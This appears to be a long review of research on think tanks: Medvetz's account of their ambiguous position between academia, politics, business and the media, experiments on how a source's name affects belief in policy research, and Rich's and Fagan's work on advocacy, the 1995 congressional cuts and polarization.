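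Few think tank experts are content with one role. Alice Rivlin of Brookings said the institution would look for someone who had written a really good book or some "not-too-academic" articles, and that newspaper pieces and a talent for speaking would be a plus. Fred Smith of the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, compared the job to a vaudeville act in which the performer juggles and sings, then runs into the audience to start the applause.

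The interviews are better evidence of how experts want to be seen than of how they behave. CJR similarly criticizes Medvetz's view that experts keep some independence, because it relies on the experts' own testimony and some rather cautious academic research. The career database doesn't have this weakness, but it can't show whether a former official at a think tank still thinks like an official.

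Medvetz also found that think tanks were starting to form a world of their own. They compared their websites and press coverage, copied one another's policy briefs and, from 1995, played in a softball league. He calls this world a "proto-field", because it has its own habits and rivalries but still depends on outsiders for money and recognition.

### Ambiguity as a source of power

In *Murky Power*, Medvetz (2012) calls think tanks boundary organizations, which owe their distinctiveness and effectiveness to their position between established institutions. Medvetz argues that this position is a strength, although not fully belonging to any of those institutions looks like a weakness. A think tank can combine resources that are rarely found together and become the go-between for people who need them.

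A think tank has to resemble academia, politics, business and the media without becoming part of any of them. On Think Tanks' *Book Review* (2014) describes think tanks as claiming, for example, academic qualifications, the relevance of the media and politicians' concern with policy, while rejecting the academic way of working, the media's shallowness and politicians' partisanship.

Newspapers often help think tank staff appear to be experts without anyone making a false claim. The journalist Joshua Micah Marshall told Medvetz that a story will usually identify someone as "a health care something at Heritage", and that this serves as the credential. The reader can't tell whether the person has a doctorate in health economics or used to write speeches.

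Medvetz's best-known case is less convincing as evidence for the value of ambiguity. In 1984 the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, promoted *Losing Ground*, Charles Murray's book on welfare reform. Social scientists objected to its selective data, and the Reagan administration thought its proposals went too far. The press discussed it at length anyway, and Medvetz, in *Think Tanks and the Rise of Savvy Policy Entrepreneurs*, counts it as an influence on Bill Clinton's 1996 welfare reform. But the book could have had this effect even if every reader knew exactly what the Manhattan Institute stood for, so the case is better evidence for the value of publicity.

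### Whether think tanks pushed out independent scholars

Medvetz's other major claim is that the main effect of think tanks' growth was "to relegate the most autonomous intellectuals to the margins of political debate", as he writes in *Thomas Medvetz's "Think Tanks in America"*, a 2012 blog post about his book. These intellectuals work outside think tanks, and by "autonomous" he means, roughly, that they choose their own questions and answer to other scholars instead of to a donor or a party.

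According to this argument, politicians and reporters want someone who has a scholar's authority, can meet a deadline and speaks plainly. Before think tanks multiplied, they sometimes had to settle for a professor who had only the authority. Policy experts can now offer all three, so politicians and reporters have less reason to call a professor.

Medvetz thinks that professors and think tanks give different advice, because a think tank that needs money, coverage and political approval can't easily question the assumptions that its donors and politicians share. After September 11, 2001, many think tank experts dropped their earlier subjects and proposed "terrorism studies". In *The Think Tank Scholar*, an interview (Bruckner 2015), Medvetz compares think tanks to the expert witnesses that each side brings to a trial, who cancel each other out. He doesn't believe that think tank experts are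 less able than professors, and he admits that professors follow fashions too, but peer review gives professors a shared standard they can use to resist outside pressure.

Medvetz also describes what happened to the Institute for Policy Studies, a think tank close to the radical left whose co-founder, Marcus Raskin, wanted to change the whole relationship between social thought and public action. In the 1970s and 1980s the FBI put it under intense surveillance, the tax authorities brought unsuccessful charges against it, and most of its sponsors left. This shows that a think tank could suffer badly for leaving the mainstream. But he calls the institute an extreme outlier, and a radical university department might also have had trouble.

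Congressional records offer a partial check on Medvetz's account and roughly fit it. Maher, Seguin and colleagues (2020), in *Social scientists' testimony before Congress in the United States between 1946-2016*, counted 15,506 testimonies by anthropologists, economists, political scientists, psychologists and sociologists. About 12 percent of these (1,884) were on behalf of think tanks. Think tank testimony began to rise in the 1960s and rose most sharply after 2000, while testimony by sociologists and psychologists fell considerably from the 1980s.

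However, economists gave more than four times as much testimony as political scientists and more than ten times as much as sociologists, and they gave the most among witnesses from universities and government as well as think tanks. Economists, rather than think tanks, may have displaced sociologists. Some think tank witnesses were trained scholars who might otherwise have testified as university researchers. Maher and colleagues state that they can't tell from their figures what influence the testimony had.

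Many scholars may simply have left the public debate by choice, given the academic incentives that Rich described. That would produce much the same newspaper and congressional counts as think tanks driving scholars out. To tell the two explanations apart, a researcher would have to find scholars who kept trying to reach Congress and see whether committees stopped inviting them. Medvetz's evidence establishes that think tanks now occupy the space between scholarship and politics, but not that they drove scholars out of it.

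### How researchers use their distance from academia

In *Credibility in Policy Expertise*, Williams (2019) extended Medvetz's approach to universities and government agencies. Williams studied 12 policy research settings in Britain, the United States and Australia, all working on international development: four universities, four think tanks, and four national or multilateral agencies. The evidence came from interviews with 75 people who produced the research and from about ten years of publications, websites and reports.

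All of them used academia as the reference point, even when they wanted to seem unlike it. Williams found that they placed themselves nearer to it or further from it in four ways:

| Distance | Nearer to academia | Further from academia |
|---|---|---|
| Disciplinary | Works within a field such as anthropology | Ignores disciplines and works on the problem |
| Epistemic | Complex, specialist research | Direct, digestible findings |
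| Temporal | Slow and rigorous | Fast and responsive |
| Economic | Pure research, done for its own sake | Research that a client will pay for |

An organization emphasizes whichever quality its audience might doubt, so neither column is better in general. The Oxford Department of International Development doesn't have to prove that it is academic, so it stresses that its research deals with policy. Few people doubt the World Bank's influence, so it stresses that its research is good by academic standards. The Institute of Development Studies, a British think tank affiliated with a university, has to stress both policy relevance and academic quality to some extent.

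Some of these contrasts reflect real constraints. One think tank researcher said that thorough work needs at least three years "but you actually have nine months". Another said that after finishing a contract, the team seldom turned the results into a publication and moved on to the next contract. But the academics also complained of rushing to publish and chasing grants, so the image of the unhurried university is partly a contrast that people at think tanks use to define themselves. Similarly, many of the researchers did consulting work, but none presented themselves as consultants.

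Williams shows more clearly than Medvetz that experts can change position from one conversation to the next. However, all 75 interviewees were involved in producing research, and Williams didn't ask the officials who read it. The study therefore shows how the interviewees try to win credibility, but not which attempts work.

### Testing the theory

The idea that think tanks must balance the four fields is hard to disprove, because observers can credit good balance when a think tank with varied ties succeeds and can always say it moved too close to one field when it fails.

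Heritage shows why the role of balance is hard to test. It had relatively few doctorates, and its largest group of experts had worked only in government, so it sits far from the center of Medvetz's own diagram. Yet it was the most prominent think tank of its time. Heritage may have balanced its political staff with scholarly titles, a large media operation and many small donors, but a fair test needs a measure of balance that researchers choose before they know which think tanks succeeded.

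Bechara, Bottom and Jang (2015), in *Organizing at the nexus of business, government, media and science*, tried to test Medvetz's claim. For about 700 American think tanks, they recorded which board members also sat on the boards of organizations in academia, government, business and the media. If Medvetz is right, such ties should increase a think tank's influence up to a point and then reduce it. They measured influence by mentions in congressional hearings, the *New York Times* and Fox News, and tracked changes within each think tank over time.

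The results partly supported the theory. For mentions in the *New York Times*, the curve was clearest for academic, government and media ties. For mentions in Congress, it was clearest for ties to academia and private equity firms. Government ties were not among the strongest results for Congress, although one might have expected them to matter most there. Academic ties fit the theory best because they showed the pattern in both places. However, a mention shows only that someone noticed a think tank, and hostile mentions count as much as respectful ones.

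### Think tanks outside the United States

Medvetz studied American think tanks, which can raise money from many donors and approach hundreds of legislators. A think tank has less reason to balance academia, politics, business and the media where a party or ministry pays for it and supplies its audience. *Policy Analysis & Think Tanks In Comparative Perspective* (Stone and Ladi, 2017) describes large differences between countries in think tanks' history, legal form, size and political standing.

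Some parts of the theory seem to apply elsewhere. Bajenova (2016) uses it to study think tanks that advise the European Union, where degrees and university experience also add to an expert's authority. *Producing and Promoting Policy Ideas*, a thesis on Canadian think tanks, found that their funding didn't match the predictions of either elite theories (think tanks serve the powerful) or pluralist theories (they are one voice among many), and built on field theory instead. But Canada, Britain and the EU all have independent universities and a free press. A country where the government controls both would be a harder test of the theory, because there may be little space between the fields for a think tank to occupy.

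Tchilingirian (2018) interviewed 53 researchers from British think tanks for *Producing Knowledge, Producing Credibility*, and raises a different objection, which is that Medvetz concentrates on organizations that call themselves think tanks and so leaves out many of the people who help to make their work credible. In Tchilingirian's account, a report gains credibility through a network that includes academics, journalists, officials and funders. This adds to Medvetz's theory more than it contradicts it, but it means that an expert's own career only partly explains why their work is seen as credible.

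### When everyone knows a think tank's politics

Tchilingirian's interviews also bear on whether ambiguity is as valuable as Medvetz thinks. The British researchers feared losing credibility if their work looked extreme or led by a funder, but also if it departed from what people expected of their organization. The director of a center-left think tank said others saw it as the guardian of a tradition on welfare spending and almost expected it to play that part in debates. Its known politics gave it a place in the discussion, but could also make people skeptical of a sound proposal simply because it didn't fit the think tank's usual line.

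Medvetz, quoted in CJR, observes that openly ideological think tanks are often as valuable to American reporters as neutral ones, since a reporter who has to present both sides needs someone from each.

Medvetz's account can accommodate think tanks whose politics are common knowledge, because the ambiguity that helps them is about what sort of organization they are. People may know which side a think tank is on and still be unsure whether it is a research institute or a lobby. Heritage, for example, never hid its conservatism but could still call its staff "fellows".

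A think tank expert's image as a disinterested scholar may not survive sustained attack. *Think Tank Sociology* (Farrell, 2008) discusses Michael O'Hanlon, a Brookings scholar whom liberal bloggers fiercely criticized for supporting George W. Bush's strategy in Iraq. Farrell suggests that the attacks, fair or not, made it hard for O'Hanlon to keep presenting himself as disinterested, and so pushed him towards a more political role. Farrell adds that Medvetz seems to have done his research in about 2003, before blogs mattered much in Washington. With blogs, a critic could check an expert's record and publicize it within hours.

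By 2015 Medvetz himself thought the label "think tank" had lost much of its value. He told Bruckner that fifteen years earlier, people in Washington would complain that an organization "isn't really acting like a think tank", which implied that think tanks had a standard to meet. By 2015, he said, few were surprised when one turned out to be a front for a political interest. If he is right, ambiguity gave think tanks power partly because people still associated the name with scholarship, and each group that used the name as cover for lobbying made it less useful to the others.

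His evidence for this change is his general impression and a conversation with a woman he stayed with in Washington, who called think tanks partisan hacks. Interviews with experts and insiders can't show how much a known name hurts a think tank's standing with ordinary readers. Measuring this requires showing people the same text under different names and comparing their reactions.

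## Experiments on who believes think-tank research

A source effect is a difference in how people judge the same text when only the name attached to it changes. Experiments assign the names at random, so the groups of readers should be alike in every other way. An ordinary survey can't separate the effect of the name from the quality of the work. The congressional staff who ranked Brookings first for credibility in Rich's 1997 survey may have been impressed by its reputation, or they may have read its studies and found them better.

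### The same text under another name

Policy analysts in government read outside research and brief senior officials and ministers on it. In *Whom Do Bureaucrats Believe?*, the political scientist Carey Doberstein (2017) gave analysts in the provincial government of British Columbia research summaries on two subjects, the minimum wage and income splitting, which lets couples share their income to lower their tax bill. The summaries came from universities, think tanks and advocacy groups that do research, such as the Canadian Labour Congress. Half of the analysts saw the real authors' names, while the other half saw the same text with the names switched at random. All of them rated each summary on a four-point scale from "very credible" to "not credible at all".

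In Public Health Post's *Do Think Tanks Matter?*, Doberstein describes two of the switches. The Fraser Institute, a prolific think tank on the Canadian right, had studied the effects of raising British Columbia's minimum wage. Under the institute's name, the study got the lowest average rating of all the minimum-wage texts. When analysts thought that University of Toronto academics had written it, the odds of their choosing a higher credibility category rose by nearly 300 percent. Analysts rated an article by University of Toronto economists very highly when it was correctly attributed, but when it carried the name of the Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives, a left-of-center think tank, the odds of a higher rating fell by 68 percent.

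Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a 50 percent chance means odds of 1 to 1. Raising those odds by 300 percent gives 4 to 1, or an 80 percent chance. Cutting the original odds by 68 percent gives 0.32 to 1, or about a 24 percent chance. The two changes are closer in size than they sound, because one multiplies the odds by four and the other divides them by about three.

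The 50 percent starting point is an assumption. The real starting points were probably different, because the Fraser text began at the bottom of the ranking and the Toronto text near the top. The table applies the same two changes to three assumed starting points.

| Assumed chance of a favorable rating under the real name | Fraser text, relabeled as Toronto | Toronto text, relabeled as the left-of-center think tank |
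|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50% | 7% |
| 50% | 80% | 24% |
| 80% | 94% | 56% |

If the Fraser text started at 20 percent and the Toronto text at 80 percent, the new names would have moved them to 50 and 56 percent. The gap would have shrunk from 60 points to 6, although the texts themselves had not changed.

*Who Do Bureaucrats Believe?* (Doberstein, 2016), presented at a conference that year, reported results from 701 analysts in four provinces and described a "credibility bonus" for academic research and a "credibility penalty" for think tanks and advocacy groups. The Fraser example can't show how large each effect was, because the switch replaced a distrusted name with a trusted one. An unattributed version of the text would have helped to separate the two effects.

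Doberstein's replication, *The Credibility Chasm in Policy Research* (2017), covered Ontario, Saskatchewan and Newfoundland, with a larger sample and more randomization. Analysts again rated academic research as much more credible than other sources, so the original result was probably not due to chance or specific to one province. In both studies, analysts found sources much less credible when they considered those sources more ideological. This suggests that advocacy tanks lose the most credibility, and that an institute closer to the university model might avoid much of that loss.

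The two studies cover only one country and two economic subjects on which many analysts would already have known the Fraser Institute's views. The analysts read excerpts, not whole reports. They only gave ratings, so the studies don't show which research the analysts would have put in a minister's briefing.

In a university press release, *Do think-tanks matter?* (2016), Doberstein complains that civil servants are taking shortcuts and "giving academics a free pass". But he also writes that most think tank reports are fundamentally advocacy, and that analysts are prudent to sort research by its source, though they may do so too strongly.

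Some discounting is sensible. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a higher minimum wage causes job losses. A university team would report losses 80 percent of the time if they were real and 20 percent if they weren't, so its report of losses should raise the analyst's estimate to 80 percent. An advocacy think tank opposed to the minimum wage would report losses 95 percent of the time if they were real and 85 percent if they weren't. Its report should raise the estimate only to about 53 percent, because it would probably have reported losses anyway. These numbers are invented, but they show how an analyst could reasonably discount a study without finding any mistake in it. The analyst should discount the study less after checking its data and methods, but an excerpt gives them little to check.

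### Party labels and the public

Ordinary voters know much less than civil servants about who writes policy research. In February 2017, Jacobsen tested 1,443 Americans on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, for *How Do Different Sources of Policy Analysis Affect Policy Preferences?* Participants chose between two policies in each of five areas, including a carbon tax or a requirement to use biofuels for the environment, and a tax credit for low earners or a minimum wage for labor.

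A control group saw only the two options. Jacobsen told everyone else that research showed one option was more cost-effective, and varied whether a liberal, a conservative or a nonpartisan organization had done the research. He described the liberal organizations as leaning Democratic, the conservative ones as leaning Republican and the nonpartisan ones as politically neutral.

In the control group, people chose the more cost-effective policy 43 percent of the time. Support rose by 12 percentage points when the research came from a nonpartisan organization, by 6 when it came from a liberal one and by 4 when it came from a conservative one. The last two figures are too close to tell apart statistically. The averages also hide a large difference between liberals and conservatives, as Jacobsen's estimates show:

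| Source of the research | Liberals | Moderates | Conservatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal organization | +8.9 points | +8.1 | +2.2* |
| Nonpartisan organization | +13.7 | +17.8 | +7.9 |
| Conservative organization | +0.2* | +5.5* | +8.9 |

*Not statistically distinguishable from zero.

Liberals ignored the conservative organization, and conservatives more or less ignored the liberal one. Conservatives responded about equally to the conservative organization and the neutral one. Liberals seem to have responded more to the neutral organization than to the liberal one, although that difference could be chance. For an institute that wants to persuade the public, being openly liberal or conservative reduced its influence on the other side in this experiment and did not measurably increase its influence on its own.

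Jacobsen concludes that partisan research can add to polarization, because it mostly reinforces what each side already thinks. But his figures suggest that it can also reduce polarization. The policy he described as more cost-effective was always the market-based one, which conservatives in the sample chose more often than liberals, by about 13 points on average. Research from a conservative organization made conservatives more likely to choose it and didn't change liberals' choices, which widened the gap by nearly 9 points. Research from a liberal organization made liberals more likely to choose it, which narrowed the gap by nearly 7. The effect may therefore depend on whether the organization's own side already tends to favor the policy its research supports. Jacobsen also cites a 2011 study of newspapers by Chiang and Knight, who found that an endorsement helped a candidate more when it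 came from a newspaper with the opposite bias.

These effects may differ in size outside an experiment. The participants read about the research and stated a preference moments later, while a voter may hear about a study months before an election. They were also younger, better educated and more often white than Americans in general, and many people on Mechanical Turk take academic surveys regularly. However, Jacobsen recruited extra conservatives to balance the sample, and participants passed his attention checks at least 96 percent of the time.

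Participants also had no reason to doubt the word "nonpartisan", because the experimenter had vouched for it. A real institute has to make that claim itself, and most American think tanks, including Heritage, can legally do so. The 12 points probably show how much neutrality helps an institute once people accept that it is neutral, and persuading them of that is difficult.

### From belief to action

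In *More than Mere Access*, Furnas, LaPira and colleagues (2023) gave 436 congressional staffers a short description of someone who approaches their office with a request. They varied who the person was, what the person wanted and what evidence came with the request. The staffers said how likely they were to take a meeting, use the information and recommend the requested position to their boss.

Donors and lobbyists were no more likely than constituents to get a meeting. But staffers were more likely to use information, and to recommend acting on it, when it came from a think tank that shared their ideology. This effect was particularly large among strong partisans and ideologically extreme staffers. The abstract doesn't give effect sizes, so the results can't be compared with Jacobsen's percentage points. It also mentions no comparison with university research, so staffers could trust professors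 more and still find aligned think tanks more useful.

Staffers also thought information from aligned think tanks reflected what constituents wanted. This is an odd inference to draw from a policy study, since an institute in Washington has no special knowledge of voters in Ohio. Staffers may treat an aligned think tank as a guide to their own side's opinion, then assume that the voters who elected their boss share it.

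The 436 staffers probably came from the Legislative Branch Capacity Working Group's *Congressional Capacity Survey*, which the same five researchers ran in late 2017. They sent it to 8,485 people and got 441 replies, a response rate of about 5 percent. The stated 4.5 percent margin of error doesn't account for any differences between people who replied and those who didn't. Two of the five researchers worked at think tanks, New America and R Street, so staffers who like think tanks may have been more willing to answer. Random assignment still makes the comparison between sources fair among those who took part, but the effect could be weaker in Congress as a whole.

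The experiment also depends on what staffers said they would do. *Ideological Alignment and Evidence-Based Policy Adoption* (García-Hombrados, Jansen and colleagues, 2024) reports a field experiment on what politicians actually did in 5,678 Spanish municipalities. The researchers wanted advice that was nonpolitical and cheap to follow. An earlier experiment in Spain had found that small improvements to a town's Wikipedia page, such as new photographs or details of local festivals, raised overnight stays by 9 percent. The researchers emailed this finding to mayors and to the councilors in charge of tourism, then checked whether anyone had improved the page.

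The message was always the same, but the institution presenting it varied. Some towns received a brief from FAES, a conservative think tank, and others from Fundación Alternativas, a progressive one, so the sender either shared or opposed the local government's politics. Others received the same brief from a professor at the London School of Economics, a respected foreign university with no obvious side in Spanish politics. Two more groups received an article in a left-wing or right-wing newspaper, and a control group received nothing.

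When the institution shared the local government's politics, towns were over 65 percent more likely than the control group to make the recommended changes. If the message had no effect, a difference that large would occur by chance about 3 times in 100. When the institution had opposing politics, towns were about as likely to make the changes as if they had been sent nothing. Think tanks and newspapers were similarly effective.

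The result for the professor is less clear. The effect was nearly half as large as that of an aligned think tank, but the researchers couldn't statistically distinguish it from the think tank's effect or from zero. If 60 of every 1,000 towns would have improved their pages anyway (an invented figure), about 99 would have done so after hearing from an aligned think tank and about 80 after hearing from the professor. Differences of this size are hard to measure precisely, even with around 950 towns in each group.

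The researchers also tried to find out at what point an opposing institution's name reduced the research's influence. Politicians who had opened the email and seen its source were just as likely to click through to the full text whichever side it came from. In a separate survey experiment, 1,600 local policymakers first gave their views on a policy that sounded beneficial and then saw research showing that it did harm. They changed their minds much more when the research came from an aligned or neutral institution than when it came from an opposing one.

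Policymakers in the survey believed a neutral source as readily as one on their own side, but in the field experiment the aligned think tank had nearly twice the effect of the neutral professor. If that difference is real, sharing a politician's ideology helps a think tank get its advice adopted in some way besides making the advice more believable. Perhaps politicians feel safer following advice from their own side, although adding a photograph of the church carries little political risk for a mayor.

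Editing Wikipedia is also a very easy request. On a tax or housing bill, an opposing think tank might do even worse because politicians would suspect its motives, or the sender might hardly matter because they would already have made up their minds. The experiment can't show which, but it is the best evidence so far that a think tank's politics affect what officials do, and it doesn't rely on self-reports.

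### Distrusted sources can still persuade

In *Unreliable yet influential?*, Cruz tested about 300 Chilean politicians in 2022 and found that sources they trusted less were no less persuasive. The experiment used interest groups, not think tanks, but it is useful because it measured trust and persuasion separately.

The politicians first rated the credibility of several sources on a seven-point scale. To discourage them from giving the answer that sounded best, Cruz asked how a politician like them would rate each source. Academics scored 5.9, a government environmental agency 5.2, the environmental group Oceana 4.4 and an association of private banks 3.6. The politicians then read short descriptions of the benefits and costs of three policies and rated each policy out of ten. Cruz varied which source had pointed out the costs. If trust matters, a policy should get a lower score when a more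 trusted source points out its costs.

In the housing example, the policy scored 5.5 when an academic made the criticism and 5.4 when a housing association did. A plan to expand nuclear energy scored 3.8 when the government agency criticized it and 4.3 when Oceana did. That difference was in the expected direction but not statistically significant. Sharing a group's ideology made no clear difference to persuasion either, although it raised trust.

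With about 300 politicians, an effect of half a point is easy to miss, so Cruz's results don't prove that the source is irrelevant. The descriptions were also short, and Cruz accepts that readers may barely have noticed the source's name. Still, the sources differed greatly in how much politicians trusted them and at most slightly in how much they persuaded. This is a reason to be cautious about Doberstein's ratings, because an analyst who marks a Fraser Institute study as "not credible at all" may still remember its argument when writing the briefing.

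Two newer American studies looked at the evidence itself. Daniel Bergan and three colleagues describe one in Good Authority's *Do policymakers listen to evidence or their own biases?* They showed 232 elected local officials either strong or weak evidence for policies such as rent control and stand-your-ground laws. Strong evidence, from several studies with large samples, raised support by about one point on a seven-point scale, while weak evidence barely changed it. They conclude that the quality of evidence mattered more than ideology. However, the sources also differed. For example, the strong evidence for cash assistance came from scholarly reviews and the weak evidence from a local news story, so the choice of source could explain some of the one-point increase.

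The other study, *What policymakers want* (Spohn, Lasky-Fink and Linos, 2026), separated the features of research more carefully. It showed 1,713 people in American local government pairs of invented program evaluations and varied 15 features at random. Participants were 28 percentage points more likely to recommend a program with a large effect than one with no effect. Using a randomized experiment instead of a focus group raised the likelihood of a recommendation by only 2.2 points, which could be chance, even though a focus group is a very poor way to measure whether a program works. Participants also tended to think a study was more rigorous simply because it reported a large effect.

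Only 0.7 percent of the people invited took part, and most participants were Democrats, so the exact figures may not hold for local government in general. The researchers also didn't vary who had written the evaluation. But if readers pay so little attention to methods, they need some other way to decide what to believe. They may well go by the author's name, and they also seem to go by the size of the claimed effect. An advocacy tank that opens its brief with a dramatic number might therefore regain some of the credibility it loses because of its name.

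### Why the audiences differ

The main experiments seem to disagree about which source does best. Much of the disagreement probably comes from differences in their participants and tasks.

| Audience | Task | Source that did best |
|---|---|---|
| Canadian policy analysts | Rate the credibility of a text | Universities |
| American online respondents | Choose between two policies | A nonpartisan organization |
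| American congressional staff | Say whether they would use information and act on it | An aligned think tank |
| Spanish local politicians | Improve a town's Wikipedia page | Aligned institutions, though not clearly ahead of a neutral one |

A civil servant has to serve ministers from whichever party wins. If a briefing relies on a Fraser Institute study, the opposition can attack the source without discussing the findings, and the analyst who chose it will look careless or biased. A university study is much safer, so analysts have a professional reason to prefer academic sources, even if they privately agree with the Fraser Institute.

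An online respondent takes no such risk, because nobody will ask them to defend their choice and their answer won't change the policy. They also have little reason to spend time on the details, so a label like "nonpartisan" or "conservative" can strongly influence their answer. Moderates, who have no side of their own to follow, responded most to the neutral label.

A congressional staffer works for a politician with known views and needs arguments that support them. An aligned think tank has an advantage over a neutral one here, because its recommendation will probably suit the staffer's boss and colleagues in the party are likely to accept it. The staffer only has to believe that the research is good enough to use, not that it is better than a professor's.

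These explanations fit the results, but nobody has tested them directly. The studies differ in country, subject and type of source as well as in audience. Furnas and colleagues and García-Hombrados and colleagues also compared how readers responded to sources that shared or opposed their politics, while Doberstein's summaries report averages for all analysts together. In Jacobsen's experiment, the nonpartisan source also did best on average, and party loyalty appeared only when he separated liberals from conservatives. Some Canadian analysts may likewise have given higher marks to the think tank on their own side, which Doberstein's averages would not show. A direct test would give the same texts and tasks to civil servants, voters and political staff in one country.

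The experiments suggest that neutrality and alignment are useful for different things. Neutral sources did at least as well as aligned ones when the experiments measured what people believed or preferred, but any advantage in influencing what political people would do belonged to aligned sources. This fits Heritage, which could have influence without Democrats' trust. Records of which think tanks Congress cites and invites to testify can show whether the same pattern holds outside experiments.

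### Reputations built over years

All of these experiments measured a reaction to a name at one moment. The Fraser Institute's name lowered the rating of a text because analysts already had an opinion of the institute, presumably formed over many years of reports and press coverage. The experiment shows how much that reputation affected ratings around 2016, but not how the institute got it or what it would take to change it. If the institute spent ten years hiring academics and publishing results that weakened its own side's case, analysts might come to trust it as they trust a university, or they might never notice. Researchers can't randomly assign such a change, so they would have to study it by following the same readers and institutes over time. Cruz suggests a smaller version of this, surveying the same legislators repeatedly over a session.

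The experiments also left out personal contact. A staffer who has got accurate answers from the same think tank expert for five years may trust that person regardless of which think tank employs them. On Think Tanks' *Stop complaining about the trust deficit* argues that relationships and personal encounters shape trust as much as facts and data do. It also describes how trust differs between countries. A survey in Peru found that citizens thought relatively well of think tanks and civil society, while only 8 percent approved of Congress. In El Salvador, people trusted the president and were growing suspicious of research organizations. Results from Canada or Spain may not apply in either country.

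Another gap in this research is the effect of rival reports. Doberstein describes "report wars" in government, in which each side produces its own study. An advocacy tank's brief might look persuasive on its own but much less so next to a university study that reaches the opposite conclusion. The two might also cancel each other out, which would favor whichever side wanted no change.

The experiments provide the least evidence about organizations that readers have never heard of, although Cruz included one by inventing the Association for Affordable Housing. Politicians rated their trust in it at about 5 out of 7, close to the government agency and higher than any of the real interest groups. Left-wing politicians trusted it about as much as the agency, while right-wing politicians gave it only 4.2, perhaps because the name sounded left-wing to them. New institutes, including those that work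 on AI, may therefore start with a fair amount of unearned trust, at least from people who can't guess their politics from their names. Nobody has followed such an institute to see how long that trust lasts.

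## What advocacy does to a think tank's influence on policy

The number of American think tanks more than quadrupled after 1970, but their influence on policy did not grow in proportion. Rich built his 2004 book around this paradox. He argues that public officials lost some of their confidence in experts generally because they knew the ideology of many think tanks, especially the newer ones, and saw how aggressively these groups sought attention.

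If Rich is right, a brief that stretches the evidence may help the advocacy think tank that publishes it in the short term, while some of the distrust it causes falls on institutes that had nothing to do with it. Each think tank then has a reason to advocate more aggressively, even if all of them would be better off with more restraint.

Rich found many think tank experts taking part in the final bargaining over policy, with some even brokering compromises. Political scientists had long expected experts to work differently. John Kingdon, a leading scholar of policymaking, thought research mostly affects policy slowly, through a "general climate of ideas", and that politicians handle the final bargaining. Experts who join the bargaining may change the bill, but they also give politicians reason to treat them as participants with something to win.

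### The evidence for Rich's paradox

Rich interviewed 135 people at think tanks and at the organizations that fund them or use their work. He also surveyed congressional staff and journalists, and studied what experts did in the debates over health care reform and telecommunications reform in the 1990s and the tax cut of 2001. He searched the floor debates on the telecommunications and tax bills for references to experts. Weaver interprets the results as showing that the roles experts play in influencing policy are "severely constrained".

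The survey had separate questions on credibility, influence and ideology, so Rich could compare a think tank's standing on each. It is good evidence of how officials and reporters saw think tanks in the 1990s, but weaker evidence of why, because advocacy, overcrowding and the growing distance between the parties could all have lowered their opinion.

Data on think tanks' visibility in the early 1990s modestly support Rich's explanation. Among 66 think tanks, those with no identifiable ideology had some advantage in getting into congressional hearings and three national newspapers, as did those based in Washington. Think tanks with a credible reputation got more attention, and more substantive attention, than ideological ones that marketed themselves hard.

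A later survey found that congressional staffers trusted think tanks and trade associations more than other private-sector advocates, though they trusted federal watchdogs most. Associations Now's *Associations, Think Tanks Have a Leg Up in Advocacy Game* (2019) describes the survey, which the Public Affairs Council and the polling firm Morning Consult conducted online with 173 staffers.

However, trusting a source doesn't always mean turning to it first. In *“R&D” Means Something Different on Capitol Hill* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2025), Sheril Kirshenbaum, a scientist who has worked in the Senate, describes interviewing 30 senior congressional staffers. Nearly all gave more weight to party leaders, committee staff and lobbyists than to universities, think tanks and other nonprofits. One said that even on nonpartisan issues, "you're still working for one side".

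Time pressure explains some of this. Issues in Science and Technology's *Washington's Media Maze* discusses a survey of where people would look for information they needed within two hours. Most chose news sites or an internet search, and only about 10 percent mentioned an academic expert. If they had a couple of days, think tanks and academic experts came first, at about 65 percent. A think tank that wants to help with urgent questions therefore has to get its work to staff before they ask, much as Heritage's founders had concluded.

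### Party-aligned think tanks and the cuts of 1995

Congress tried to reduce its dependence on outside experts in the 1970s by building up its own staff of analysts, according to *Political Credibility*, the chapter of Rich's book that introduces the survey. Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment and the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates what bills will cost, and gave more work to its existing research agencies, including the Congressional Research Service.

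In 1995 a new Republican majority abolished the Office of Technology Assessment and cut the other agencies. In *Information Wars* (2020), the political scientist E. J. Fagan calculates that the budget, research and technology offices together lost about a quarter of their staff that year, and another 12 percent after a 2011 budget law. Congressional committees lost about a third of their staff in 1995.

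Fagan studied party-aligned think tanks, which regularly supply one party's leaders with proposals and evidence, over the same period. He chose Heritage and AEI on the Republican side, and the Center for American Progress and the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities on the Democratic side. AEI fits the group awkwardly, because Fagan thinks it works more like a university without students.

He found 856 witnesses from the four think tanks at congressional hearings between 1973 and 2016, an average of about 39 per two-year Congress. Their appearances per hearing rose slowly at first, jumped in 1995, fell back, and rose again from the late 2000s before dropping in 2015 and 2016.

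To test whether a Congress with fewer analysts simply needed more outside help of every kind, Fagan counted witnesses from Harvard, Stanford and Yale. They fell from about seven per hundred hearings to three, while witnesses from Brookings stayed at one or two. The figures suggest that committees were changing whom they listened to as well as looking outside for help, though three universities and one think tank can't represent all nonpartisan expertise.

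Heritage had also argued for weakening Congress. In the late 1980s it published *The Imperial Congress*, with a foreword by Newt Gingrich, who became Speaker in 1995. The book's stated concern was the separation of powers, at a time when Republicans kept winning the presidency and a Democratic Congress kept getting in their way. Fagan suspects that Republicans also expected neutral analysts to give them unwelcome answers about plans such as welfare reform. Whatever the motive, the cuts removed some of Heritage's competition, which can increase a think tank's influence even if no one trusts it more.

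### Whether these think tanks polarized Congress

Fagan also makes the larger claim that party-aligned think tanks helped push the parties apart. He measures polarization with a standard score that places members of Congress on a left–right scale based on their votes. The distance between the average Democrat and the average Republican was between 0.5 and 0.6 for decades before 1978 and reached 0.85 by 2015–16.

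Heritage's inflation-adjusted revenue and polarization had a correlation of 0.98, but this is weak evidence of a link, because any two things that grow steadily for forty years will be strongly correlated. Fagan therefore removed the long-term trend from each series to test whether polarization was unusually high when Heritage's revenue was unusually high, or soon afterwards.

| Measure of think tank activity | Share of variation in polarization it accounts for, same Congress | Share one Congress later |
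|---|---|---|
| Heritage's revenue | 37% | 29% |
| Witnesses per hearing, all four think tanks | 1%* | 21% |
| Mentions in four major news outlets | No significant relationship | No significant relationship |

*Not statistically distinguishable from zero.

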